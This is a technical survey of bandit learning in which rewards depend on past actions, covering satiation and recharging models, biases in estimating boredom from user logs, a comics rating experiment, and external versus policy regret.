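# Bandit models with rewards that depend on past actions

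## What a bandit problem is and how past actions can enter the reward

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options, finds out how good each one is only by trying it, and aims to maximize the total reward. The options are called arms and choosing one is called a pull, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different, unknown payouts. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, traces the problem to Thompson, who asked in 1933 how to divide patients between two treatments with unknown success rates so that few get the worse one. In 1952, Robbins recast it as sampling from two unknown populations and showed that a sampling rule can reach the best possible average reward in the long run.

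A music service that picks the genre of a listener's next track faces a bandit problem. If it chooses among ten genres for each of 10,000 tracks, it has K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds. The reward is 1 if she plays the track to the end and 0 if she skips it. In the standard model, which Slivkins (2019) sets out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the learner does not know. Every pull is an independent draw from that distribution, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. The mean reward $\mu_i$ of genre $i$ is then the share of its tracks that she would finish.

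Because single rewards are noisy, the service has to spend some rounds on exploration (pulling arms to learn about them) before it can rely on exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best). Suppose there are only two genres, and she finishes 60% of jazz tracks and 50% of folk tracks. The service plays one of each and from then on always plays the genre with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, she skips the jazz track and finishes the folk track. The service then never plays jazz again, because the jazz average is zero and the folk average will always stay above zero. This loses an average of 0.1 finished tracks per round. Multiplying by the 0.2 probability gives an expected loss of 0.02 per round, or about 200 finished tracks in 10,000 rounds. The lecture slides *Multi-Armed Bandits* show that for any two arms with $\mu_1 > \mu_2$, the expected loss under this rule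 is at least $(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)(T-1)$.

The usual name for such a loss is regret, the reward of a benchmark policy minus the reward the learner collected. In the standard problem the benchmark is to pull the best arm in every round. If $\mu^*$ is the highest mean and $a_t$ the arm pulled in round $t$,

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}.$$

Equivalently, one can multiply each arm's gap (how far its mean lies below $\mu^*$) by the number of times the learner pulled that arm, and add up the products.

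Upper confidence bounds are a common way to keep regret low. After $n_i$ pulls of arm $i$, the learner gives it the score

$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_i}}$$

and pulls the arm with the highest score. An arm can score well because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it, so one rule covers both exploitation and exploration. For T = 10,000 the added term is 0.43 after 100 pulls and 0.14 after 1,000. It is wide enough that, with very high probability, every arm's true mean stays within that distance of its average throughout. This limits how often a bad arm can win. The best arm's score is at least $\mu^*$, while the score of an arm with gap $\Delta$ is at most its own mean plus twice the added term. To be pulled, then, the arm needs an added term of at least $\Delta/2$, which stops being possible after about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ pulls. With a gap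 of 0.3 that is roughly 820 of the 10,000 rounds.

### What a regret rate means

Theorems about bandit algorithms usually give a rate, such as "regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$". With K = 10 and T = 10,000, this expression is about 316, or 0.03 per round. If the service runs four times as long, the total doubles to about 632 and the loss per round halves. If regret grows more slowly than T, it is called sublinear, and the average loss per round tends to zero. The service that stuck to its first impression has linear regret, and its expected loss per round never shrinks.

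Rates leave out constant factors and often logarithms, so 316 does not predict how many tracks the service will lose, but rates can be used to compare how regret grows. A simpler method tries every arm equally often at the start and then commits to the one with the best average. Slivkins proves a regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for it, up to a logarithmic factor. When the number of rounds rises from 10,000 to 40,000, this expression grows from 1,000 to about 2,520, while $\sqrt{KT}$ only doubles.

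Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, show that for any algorithm, some set of reward distributions forces an expected regret of at least about $\sqrt{KT}/20$. In the hard case, nine genres have a mean of 0.5 and the tenth has a mean higher by $\sqrt{K/T}$, here about 0.03. Some genre gets at most T/K = 1,000 pulls, which is too few to tell 0.53 from 0.50 reliably. Missing a gap of 0.03 for most of 10,000 rounds adds around 300 to the regret. Upper confidence bounds come within a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of this limit, and a refinement called MOSS reaches it up to a constant, so the best worst-case rate for arms with fixed means is known.

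### Letting past pulls into the reward

All of this assumes a fixed mean reward. In one of Slivkins's examples, a news site shows a headline to a new visitor in each round, and each visitor is drawn independently from the same population. Each visitor sees only one headline, so repetition can't bore them. The music service plays to one person all evening, and her fourth jazz track in a row may not be worth as much to her as the first. Tastes can also drift for reasons unrelated to the service, such as the season. Liu and Jia (2026), in *Bellman-Centric Learning*, distinguish such drift from what they call endogenous non-stationarity, where the learner's own recent decisions change later rewards.

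Models of the endogenous kind replace the constant $\mu_i$ with a function that gives the arm's expected reward from a reward state, which is a summary of past actions. The table lists five such summaries, each computed just before round $t$. In the formulas, $x_{i,s}$ is 1 if the learner pulled arm $i$ in round $s$ and 0 otherwise.

| Reward state | Formula | Everyday example | What happens while the arm is idle |
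|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pulls | $n_{i,t} = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} x_{i,s}$ | A solver gets better at one setter's crosswords with each one she finishes | Nothing |
| Time since the last pull | $\tau_{i,t} = t - \max\{s<t : x_{i,s}=1\}$ | A song she is sick of today is welcome again next month | Rises by 1 each round |
| Count over the last $m$ rounds | $c_{i,t} = \sum_{s=t-m}^{t-1} x_{i,s}$ | Pasta on four of the last seven evenings | Falls as old pulls drop out of the window |
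| Stock that pulls raise and time erodes | $z_{i,t+1} = \rho\,(z_{i,t} + x_{i,t})$, with $0<\rho<1$ | A coffee habit that each cup strengthens and each day without coffee weakens | Shrinks by the factor $\rho$ each round |
| Whether the user is still present | $h_{t+1} = h_t\, b_t$, where $b_t$ is 1 with probability $q_{a_t}$ and 0 otherwise | A subscriber who may cancel after any bad film | Can drop to 0 for good, for all arms at once |

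In the first four rows, the expected reward is a function $f_i$ of the arm's state, and the shape of $f_i$ models a psychological effect. A reward that falls with the number of pulls can represent boredom, while one that rises can represent skill or an acquired taste. In the last row, the expected reward is $h_t\,\mu_{a_t}$, which is zero once the user has left.

The choice of reward state determines which histories the model treats as the same. For example, suppose Anna and Ben are two listeners about to start round 10. Anna heard jazz in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 8, and Ben heard it in rounds 5, 6, 7 and 8. Both have heard jazz four times, most recently two rounds ago, so a model that uses only the total count or only the time since the last pull must predict the same enjoyment for both, however much data it has. But over the last five rounds Anna's count is 1 and Ben's is 4, and with $\rho =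 0.5$ her stock is 0.26 and his is 0.47. A model using the five-round count or the stock can therefore represent Ben being fed up with jazz when Anna is not.

Published models often refine one of these summaries. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, use the time $\tau$ since the last pull. The mean reward of arm $i$ is $p_i(\tau)$, which never decreases as $\tau$ grows and stops increasing after a known recovery time. Their motivating example is a social media feed whose user loses interest when it keeps showing the same source. The time since the last pull is the same after two plays in a row as after ten. Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2022), in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, remove this limitation by using a state that is $+5$ if the arm has been idle for five rounds and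 $-5$ if the learner has just pulled it five times in a row, so boredom can grow during a streak. Liu and Jia use the last $m$ actions. In a special case of their model, the reward of arm $i$ is $(1+c_{i,t})^{b}\,\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the unknown appeal of the arm when fresh and the exponent $b$ is known. With $b=-1$, three recent plays cut the reward to a quarter, while a positive $b$ makes the reward grow with recent use.

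The last column of the table separates rested arms from restless ones, a distinction that matters throughout the subject. A rested arm's reward state changes only when the learner pulls it, while a restless arm's state can also change when the learner pulls something else. Arms are rested if their rewards depend on pull counts, and restless if they depend on the other summaries in the table. Usage varies, though. Laforgue and colleagues call their arms "neither rested nor restless" because a pull and a pause change the state in different ways, but Niño-Mora's definition makes them restless because their state can change during a pause. The classical restless model also assumes that arms change state independently of one another. A user's departure violates this assumption because it ends the rewards of every arm together.

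### Markov decision processes with special structure

When pulls change later rewards, an arm can be worth pulling for its effect on the rewards of other arms. Laforgue and colleagues give an example with two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 after a pause of at least one round and only a small amount $\epsilon$ otherwise, and the second always gives 0. A greedy policy, which pulls the arm with the highest expected reward now regardless of the effect on later rewards, pulls the first arm in every round and collects $1+(T-1)\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and T = 10,000, that is about 101, while alternating between the arms collects 5,000. The greedy policy does worse even when the rewards are fully known, so better estimates would not help it. The regret formula must also change, because there is no longer a single $\mu^*$ to multiply by T. Two replacements are external regret and policy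 regret.

The general framework for such choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an expected reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action alone. A policy assigns an action to each state. Every model in the table fits this framework, with the arms as actions and the list of all the arms' reward states as the state. Depending on the model, pulling arm $i$ either adds 1 to $n_i$ or resets $\tau_i$ to 1 and adds 1 to every other arm's $\tau$. For the window count, the state must instead be the sequence of the last $m$ actions, because the counts alone do not determine which pull is about to drop out of the window. Liu and Jia use this sequence as their state.

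Bandits of this kind need a theory of their own because standard methods for solving Markov decision processes scale poorly with the number of arms. If each arm can be in one of ten states, two arms have up to 100 joint states and ten arms have up to ten billion. Niño-Mora notes that the number of equations to solve in dynamic programming, the textbook method, grows exponentially with the number of arms. A general shortcut is unlikely, since Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that restless bandits are PSPACE-hard even when all state changes are deterministic. This means they are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Rested arms can be far easier, since a policy that scores each arm from its own state alone (the Gittins index) is optimal for them under discounting. The corresponding Whittle index for restless arms is in general a heuristic.

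The special structure helps most with learning. Except for user departures, every update in the table is plain arithmetic once $m$ or $\rho$ is fixed, so the learner only has to estimate the reward functions. Each of these depends on one arm's own state. Ten arms with ten states each have 100 unknown means, which 10,000 rounds of data can estimate at least roughly, whereas a method that treats each of the ten billion joint states as a separate case will never visit most of them. Papadigenopoulos and colleagues therefore place such models between bandits and reinforcement learning, which studies learning in general Markov decision processes whose workings are unknown.

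Liu and Jia compare regret guarantees for rewards that depend on the last $m$ actions. For UCRL2, a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, the guarantee multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by $K^{m+1/2}$, where $K$ is the number of arms and $T$ the number of rounds. With ten arms and a memory of five rounds, this factor is about 316,000, which makes the guarantee useless for any realistic $T$. Their own algorithm assumes that the effect of memory is known and that the rewards are linear in a few unknown parameters. Under those assumptions, the length of the memory only adds a term to the regret, and apart from logarithmic factors that term does not grow with $T$. The guarantee does not cover computing time. The algorithm still has to plan over sequences of past actions, which is practical when there are few of them or when the application offers a shortcut, and otherwise requires numerical approximation.

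## Testing and estimating reward dynamics from user data

Before choosing among these reward states, one has to find out whether past exposure changes a person's enjoyment at all. Comparing an item's average ratings in a service's log from users' first, second and third viewings is an unreliable test, because the service decided who would see the item again. The averages can show a clear trend even if nobody's taste has changed.

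Suppose half the users like a song with probability 0.8 whenever they hear it, the other half like it with probability 0.2, and these probabilities never change. The service plays the song again only to users who liked it the last time. At the first exposure, the average liking is 0.50. Of the users who hear the song a second time, 80% belong to the enthusiastic half, so the average rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By the third exposure, enthusiasts make up 94% of the audience and the average is 0.76. An analyst would conclude that the song grows on people, and an algorithm designed for rising arms might keep playing it to people who will never like it. In general, if each user has a fixed probability $p$ of liking the item, the average at exposure $n$ is

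$$\frac{E[p^{\,n}]}{E[p^{\,n-1}]},$$

which never falls as $n$ grows, and which rises from the first exposure to the second whenever users differ.

Comparing each user only with herself does not solve the problem. Under the same rule, a user's sequence ends with her first dislike, so someone who heard the song exactly three times liked it twice and then disliked it. Every completed sequence of two or more exposures follows this pattern, so a regression with a separate baseline for each user would find strong boredom. Pooling the users makes the same log appear to show an acquired taste, although neither effect exists.

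Reweighting can correct such a log if the service randomizes some of its recommendations. For example, if it also replays the song to a random 10% of the users who disliked it, and the analyst counts each of those users ten times, the average at the second exposure returns to 0.50. If the service never replays a disliked song, no weighting can recover the missing ratings. Outside researchers often have even less data. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that public datasets often contain ratings but not the sequence of recommendations that each user received. Without that sequence, researchers cannot compute the time since the last pull or any of the other reward states.

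### Boredom and repetition in consumption logs

Several groups have studied logs of what people chose to consume. In *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2014) studied which previously consumed items people return to. Their data included location check-ins, clicks on businesses in Google Maps, clicks on English Wikipedia pages and the last 10,000 videos that YouTube users had watched. The strongest predictor was how recently a person had consumed an item, with more recent items more likely to be consumed again.

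Even if tastes are fixed, replays can become less likely as the time since the last play grows, because recently played songs are more likely to be favourites. This pattern therefore doesn't rule out models in which enjoyment recovers with rest. Suppose a listener plays one song with probability 0.2 in every round and another with probability 0.02. Right after she has played a song, the chance that she replays it in the next round, averaged over the two songs, is 0.11. A song that she still hasn't replayed after ten rounds is probably the one she rarely plays, so the average chance drops to about 0.04, although her chance of playing each song hasn't changed.

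The quantity in this example is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with durations. It is the chance that someone returns now, given that she hasn't returned yet. *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention* (Kapoor, 2014) uses hazard rates to measure changing preferences from activity logs. For one listener with a fixed taste for one song, the rate is constant. Mixing songs or listeners with different constant rates can only make the combined rate fall with time, so a rising combined rate is better evidence of recovery. However, a listener who plays the same song every Friday would also produce a rising rate.

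*Just in Time Recommendations* (Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues, 2015; also a chapter of Kapoor's thesis) modelled boredom directly, using listening data from Last.fm. In the model, a listener is in one of two hidden states with respect to each song, either "sensitization", when she is highly engaged with it, or "boredom", when she has lost interest. Each state lasts for a random length of time and has its own distribution of gaps between plays, so the sequence of gaps helps to infer which state she is in. The model predicted better than existing methods when listeners would return to a song. It also improved recommendations, because a system could hold back a song during boredom and bring it back afterwards. This is good evidence that listening alternates between phases with different gaps. It is harder to tell whether the long gaps come from boredom, since a listener who is busy or travelling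 also leaves long gaps.

In many datasets, the gaps between uses of an item grow longer before the person abandons it, but this may not be evidence of boredom either. In *Modeling User Consumption Sequences*, Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) built a simple model of repeat consumption without boredom, and it predicted the same pattern. They attribute the pattern to the analyst selecting items that people gave up and looking back from the end.

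A coin-toss example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a listener's first gap between plays of a song is one day, and a fair coin toss decides whether each later gap is twice or half as long as the previous one. The analyst counts the song as abandoned once a gap reaches 64 days. Every abandoned song then ends with gaps of 16, 32 and 64 days. The gap before 64 must be 32, and the one before that must be 16, because a gap of 64 would have ended the sequence earlier. Although a gap is always as likely to halve as to double, the listener seems to be getting more bored. The analyst can avoid this problem by looking forward from a fixed point, such as the tenth play, and including songs the listener never abandoned. Listeners may still get bored, but growing gaps before abandonment are not enough to show it.

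In a newer log study, *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) examined when more variety stops making recommendations more useful. They ran four recommendation algorithms on about one million film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and 19 million plays from 1,000 Last.fm users. One of their measures of variety was how evenly a list spread over different kinds of content. Their main measure of usefulness was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the list contained the item the user chose next. They grouped the lists from least to most varied and defined a user's saturation point as the first step up in variety at which usefulness did not rise. Hit rates often levelled off or fluctuated as variety increased, and for one algorithm on Last.fm they fell steadily. Users with short histories reached saturation earlier than others.

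However, the users never saw these lists, so a hit means that the algorithm predicted a choice they made without its help. A varied list may miss more often simply because it includes items unlike those the user usually picks. The finding about short histories could also be due to chance. If variety had no effect, about half the users would appear to saturate at the first step by chance. With fewer observations per user, chance can more easily hide a real benefit, so short histories would tend to produce early saturation even if all users responded to variety in the same way.

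### A field test with comics

Liu and colleagues avoided the selection problem by fixing the order of recommendations in advance. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read 50 comics in less than half an hour and rated each one from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series of different genres, so K = 5 and T = 50. The researchers chose comics because they are quick to read and few people have strong opinions about them beforehand. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks.

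Some participants picked the genres themselves and others received recommendations from standard bandit algorithms. The test for changing preferences uses the 78 people who read the comics in one of two fixed orders. For the 40 people in the CYCLE group, the comics cycled through the five genres. The 38 in the REPEAT group read all ten comics of one genre before moving to the next. Both groups read the same ten comics from each genre in the same relative order. If each arm, here a genre, had a fixed mean reward, its average rating should differ between the groups only by chance. To estimate how large a chance difference could be, the researchers randomly reassigned participants to the two groups 10,000 times and recomputed the difference each time.

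The table shows the average rating under CYCLE minus the average rating under REPEAT. Heavy readers are those who read comics every day, and light readers are all the others.

| Genre | All readers | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gag | 0.13 | 0.64 | −0.56 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | 1.27 | −0.69 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.65 |
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | 1.48 | −0.66 |

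Across all readers, the differences for family comics and both political genres were significant at the researchers' 10% level after correction for five tests. Only the two political genres would be significant at the 5% level. In every genre, light readers gave higher ratings under CYCLE, while heavy readers gave higher ratings under REPEAT. These effects almost cancel for office comics, so the overall average shows little difference even though order seems to matter to both groups. A model with one reward function for all readers would not capture this split. The researchers suggest that light readers may still be exploring what they like, or that the two groups may satiate at different rates.

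These results are tentative, partly because each cell of the split contains only 16 to 23 people. Over all 50 comics, the average rating was 6.33 under CYCLE and 6.03 under REPEAT. Judging from the published ranges, participants' own averages had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. The published confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled the ratings at each position separately, which ignores the similarity among one person's ratings. The experiment is worth repeating with many more people.

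General fatigue is another complication. If readers lost 0.03 points of enjoyment with every comic, whatever its genre, the genre in the last REPEAT block would score 0.54 lower than under CYCLE, because its comics come 18 places later on average. The genre in the first block would score 0.54 higher. These effects cancel out over the five genres, so steady fatigue can't explain why light readers preferred CYCLE in all of them, but it could explain some of the variation between genres.

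### Designing a test

The most direct test is to assign histories at random and then compare ratings of the same item. Well-chosen histories can also show which reward state is needed. In each row of the table, two randomly assigned groups hear jazz in different rounds and then rate the same jazz track in round 10. The middle row uses Anna's and Ben's histories from the earlier example.

| Rounds in which the two groups heard jazz | A difference in ratings rules out models that use only |
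|---|---|
| 3 or 8 | The total count |
| 1, 2, 3, 8 or 5, 6, 7, 8 | The total count, or the time since the last pull |
| 5, 9 or 8, 9 | The total count, the time since the last pull, or the count over the last five rounds |

If the last row shows a difference, the decaying stock remains a candidate, as does a state that records the length of the current streak. Artists or genres should also be assigned to histories at random, so that fatigue and track quality affect all histories equally. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a difference of 0.5 points with 80% probability at the 5% level takes about 16 × (2/0.5)² = 256 people per history. Fewer people are needed if each person rates several genres under different histories.

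The analysis then has to separate differences between users from changes within a user. A simple model for the rating that user $u$ gives to arm $i$ in round $t$ is

$$y_{u,i,t} = a_{u,i} + g(t) + f_u(s_{u,i,t}) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $a_{u,i}$ is how much this user likes the arm when it is fresh, $g(t)$ captures fatigue that affects every arm, and $f_u$ is the effect of the reward state $s_{u,i,t}$. Letting $f_u$ vary between users allows for opposite reactions like those of the light and heavy comic readers. With only a few ratings per person, it is safer to estimate $f_u$ for groups, or to pull each person's estimate towards the group average. The baselines $a_{u,i}$ do not correct for a lack of random assignment. For example, fitting this model to a log that stops after the first dislike would still indicate boredom where there is none.

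One can choose between reward states by fitting the same model with each and comparing predictions on held-out data. The candidates should always include a version with no dynamics, in which users differ but never change. It makes sense to hold out whole users, and also some whole schedules. A bandit policy may later produce histories that were rare in the data, such as a long rest followed by three plays in a row, and a model that predicts ordinary listening well can fail on those.

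Sometimes two candidates will predict almost equally well, and the choice between them then matters little. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, prove for one class of models that if the effects of past actions fade geometrically, a finite window of recent actions gives a good approximation. How long the window must be depends on the rate of fading. For the stock in the earlier table with $\rho = 0.5$, pulls more than five rounds old contribute at most 3% of the stock's maximum. With $\rho = 0.9$, it takes 33 rounds to get down to 3%. (Algorithms for rebounding bandits, in which satiation builds up and fades, can estimate such parameters while they run.)

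### Learning about an item or changing taste

A real change in someone's choices can come from her learning what she likes, without any change in her taste. The working paper *Preference Discovery* distinguishes this kind of learning from learning about objective circumstances. Suppose a listener expects to enjoy jazz at 4 out of 10 but would in fact enjoy it at 6, and each track closes 30% of the gap between her expectation and her experience. After one track she expects 4.6, and after two 5.02. She will choose jazz more often as her expectation rises, while her enjoyment stays at 6. She may also never learn how much she enjoys jazz. The paper identifies tastes for things that people rarely encounter, or expect to dislike, as among the most likely to remain undiscovered.

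An experiment with music shows that choices and enjoyment can diverge. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had 140 people choose a musical style 50 times, each time listening to a one-minute sample and rating it out of 10. About half chose between familiar styles such as pop and classical, and the others between traditional music from four parts of the world. In the unfamiliar group, choices became more concentrated on particular styles after the first 12 rounds, as one would expect if people were finding out what they liked. Yet their average rating fell from 5.07 in those first rounds to 4.72 in the second half. An analyst with only a log of their choices would have seen signs of a growing attachment to the styles they played most.

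To explain both trends, Lévy-Garboua and colleagues fitted a model in which a listener gradually learns her fixed underlying taste while repetition reduces her enjoyment. The expected rating is the underlying taste plus $\alpha/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of times she has played the style, including the current one. With familiar music they estimated $\alpha = 1.84$, so the expected rating falls by about 0.75 between the first and the tenth play. Because the model holds the underlying taste constant, an acquired taste that offsets part of the satiation would appear only as a smaller $\alpha$. Participants also picked the styles themselves, which reintroduces some of the selection problem.

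To separate learning from changes in enjoyment, a test should ask people how much they expect to enjoy an item before they try it, and how much they enjoyed it afterwards. If the ratings stay level and expectations move towards them, people are learning. If the ratings themselves move, enjoyment has changed. A second test after a long break then helps to distinguish satiation, which should have faded by then, from an acquired taste, which may well have lasted. Bundling makes exposure to different goods correlated, as Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) point out in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, a theoretical analysis of how firms and platforms shape what consumers discover about their own preferences. If a service always plays two artists together, an analyst will find it hard to tell which of them a listener has come to like, so the pairings should also vary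 at random.

Few teams will have all of these data. The table lists what each common source leaves open and what would help to settle it.

| Data | What they cannot tell apart | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from a service that repeats only what users liked | A change in users and a change in who is still being shown the item | Random repeats after dislikes, with known probabilities |
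| Records of plays without ratings | Boredom, lack of time and a better alternative | Short surveys during long gaps |
| Recommendation lists tested on old logs | Lists that users would dislike and lists that merely fail to predict their past choices | Showing the lists to randomly chosen users |
| Ratings from one session with assigned orders | Falling enjoyment and rising standards; temporary and lasting effects | Asking people to choose between items as well as rate them, and testing again weeks later |
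| Ratings of items that people chose themselves | The effect of repetition and the reasons for repeating | Assigning some of the items at random |

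## Choosing what to measure regret against

Regret compares a learning algorithm with a benchmark policy, so judging an algorithm requires choosing a benchmark as well as modeling how pulls change rewards. When pulls affect later rewards, "always pull the best arm" can mean two different things, and under one of them a poor policy can have zero regret.

Suppose a listener's enjoyment of genre A is always 0.5, while her enjoyment of genre B grows as she hears more of it. Her first B track gives a reward of 0.1, and each later one gives 0.1 more than the last, up to 1. A service that plays A for all T = 20 rounds collects 10. The usual regret calculation scores each arm in the state left by the service's own actions. Since the service never plays B, a B track would have given 0.1 in every round, or 2 in total. A therefore counts as the best arm, and the regret is zero. But if the service had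 played B from the start, it would have collected 5.5 in the first ten rounds and 10 in the last ten, for a total of 15.5.

A little exploration would not correct the mistake. After one trial, the next B track yields only 0.2, and B's reward per play does not exceed A's until its sixth play. The horizon also matters, because both genres yield a total of 4.5 over nine rounds, so B is the better choice only if the listener stays for at least ten.

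### Three kinds of regret

Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the expected reward in round $t$ if the learner has pulled arms $a_1,\dots,a_t$ so far. The calculation that gave zero is external regret:

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

The first sum changes the current action but keeps the learner's own history. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that no policy could collect these rewards. The learner would have to pull one arm throughout while the user reacted as if it had pulled others. They define policy regret, which changes the history as well. Against constant actions, it is

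$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\dots,a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

In the example this is 15.5 − 10 = 5.5. Complete policy regret extends the comparison to every sequence of pulls:

$$\max_{b_1,\dots,b_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(b_1,\dots,b_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

If the learner randomizes, one takes expectations. With fixed mean rewards, all three definitions reduce to the regret of the standard problem.

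A variant of the two-arm example from Laforgue and colleagues shows how the last two benchmarks differ. Song C gives a reward of 1 if the service did not play it in the previous round and 0.4 if it did, while filler track D always gives 0. The table covers both examples over 20 rounds.

| What the service plays | Reward | External regret | Policy regret against constant actions | Complete policy regret |
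|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (B available) | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always B (A available) | 15.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C (D available) | 8.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| C and D in turn, starting with C | 10 | 4 | −1.4 | 0.4 |

Alternating between C and D earns more than always playing C, yet its external regret is higher. The benchmark gives C its full reward in the ten rounds when it is fresh and another 0.4 in each of the ten rounds when it should be resting. That makes 14, although no sequence of pulls can earn more than 10.4. (The best sequence alternates until round 19 and then plays C once more.)

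Arora and colleagues add that an algorithm can achieve low external regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose one advertisement irritates the listener so much that she skips whatever comes next. If the service plays that advertisement in every round, it earns no reward, but its external regret stays small because she would have skipped any other track too.

A benchmark can also lie between the best single arm and the best sequence of arms. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies learning against an adaptive opponent and measures regret against the best fixed policy, scored with the responses the opponent would have made to that policy. A fixed policy can still choose different actions depending on what it observes.

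### What limited memory makes possible

If past actions can affect rewards forever, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret, even against constant actions. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses only the learner's first action. With K arms, every algorithm has some arm that it pulls first with probability at least 1/K. Suppose a service puts a user off for good if it opens with that arm. Every later reward is then 0 whatever the service does, but if it opens with any other arm, every later reward is 1. The expected policy regret over T rounds is then at least (T − 1)/K, or about 1,000 for ten arms and 10,000 rounds. External regret is zero, because all arms give the same reward after the first round.

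This result is compatible with published guarantees of order $\sqrt{T}$ against "adaptive adversaries". An adversary in this literature is whatever process sets the rewards, and it is adaptive if it reacts to past actions. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) explains that those guarantees concern external regret. EXP3, a standard randomized algorithm for rewards that may change arbitrarily, has such a guarantee, but its policy regret can still be linear. Arora and colleagues describe a case in which each arm's loss equals EXP3's current probability of pulling it, as with a user who tires of whatever the algorithm favours. EXP3 drifts towards pulling all K arms equally often and loses about 1/K per round, while the total loss from sticking to any one arm would grow more slowly than T.

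Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the reward depends only on the current action and the previous $m$ actions. In this case, Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks of length $\tau > m$. At the start of each block, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses an arm, which the learner pulls $\tau$ times. The bandit algorithm receives only the block's average reward and treats the block as a single round.

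Suppose the listener's enjoyment depends on the last three tracks as well as the current one, and each block has 20 tracks. Only the first three tracks of a block can still reflect the previous genre. She enjoys the other 17 exactly as much as if the service had played this genre from the start, so the block's average is close to what policy regret needs. If the bandit algorithm has external regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the blocked version is at most

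$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term accounts for the bandit algorithm's mistakes, each of which lasts for a whole block. The second term covers the $m$ affected rounds at the start of each block, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. When $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt{J}$, a block length of order $T^{1/3}$ balances these two terms and gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

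For EXP3, the leading term of the bound is $(m+1)(7K\ln K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With ten arms and $m = 3$, this is about 10,100 for 10,000 rounds, more than the learner could lose. For a million rounds it is about 218,000, or 0.22 per round. The guarantee is therefore informative only over very long horizons. Arora and colleagues extend it to benchmarks that switch arms a fixed number of times, but this does not help with song C because the best sequence there switches in almost every round.

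Whether a learner can beat $T^{2/3}$ depends on what else changes the rewards. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study a user who adds a fixed loss whenever the learner switches arms, which requires a memory of only one round. In their hard case, the losses of two arms follow the same random walk, except that one is always lower by $T^{-1/3}$. Staying with one arm reveals only the walk, so the learner has to switch to find out which arm is better. With a million rounds, the gap is 0.01, and detecting it takes on the order of 10,000 switches. Those switches add about 10,000 to the learner's loss, but without them it risks losing an extra 0.01 in each of the million rounds, which also adds up to 10,000.

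Their construction lets losses drift outside a fixed range. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) fix this with a random walk that stays within bounds, and prove a lower bound of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. In *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, Feng and Loh (2018) prove a $T^{2/3}$ lower bound even when the learner sees the losses of all arms, again with a memory of one round. In their construction, the loss from an action arrives one round late, so the learner sees only the consequences of its earlier actions.

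All these lower bounds require rewards that drift for reasons other than the learner's actions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if each arm's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is possible despite switching costs, up to a factor that grows extremely slowly. A service may therefore do better than the $T^{2/3}$ bound if its listeners' tastes change only in response to its own choices.

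*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory and instead assumes that the total size of the reactions to past actions is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. This assumption would suit a listener who remembers everything but reacts weakly. The user in the impossibility proof violates it because one early choice changes every later reward by 1.

### Competing with every sequence of pulls

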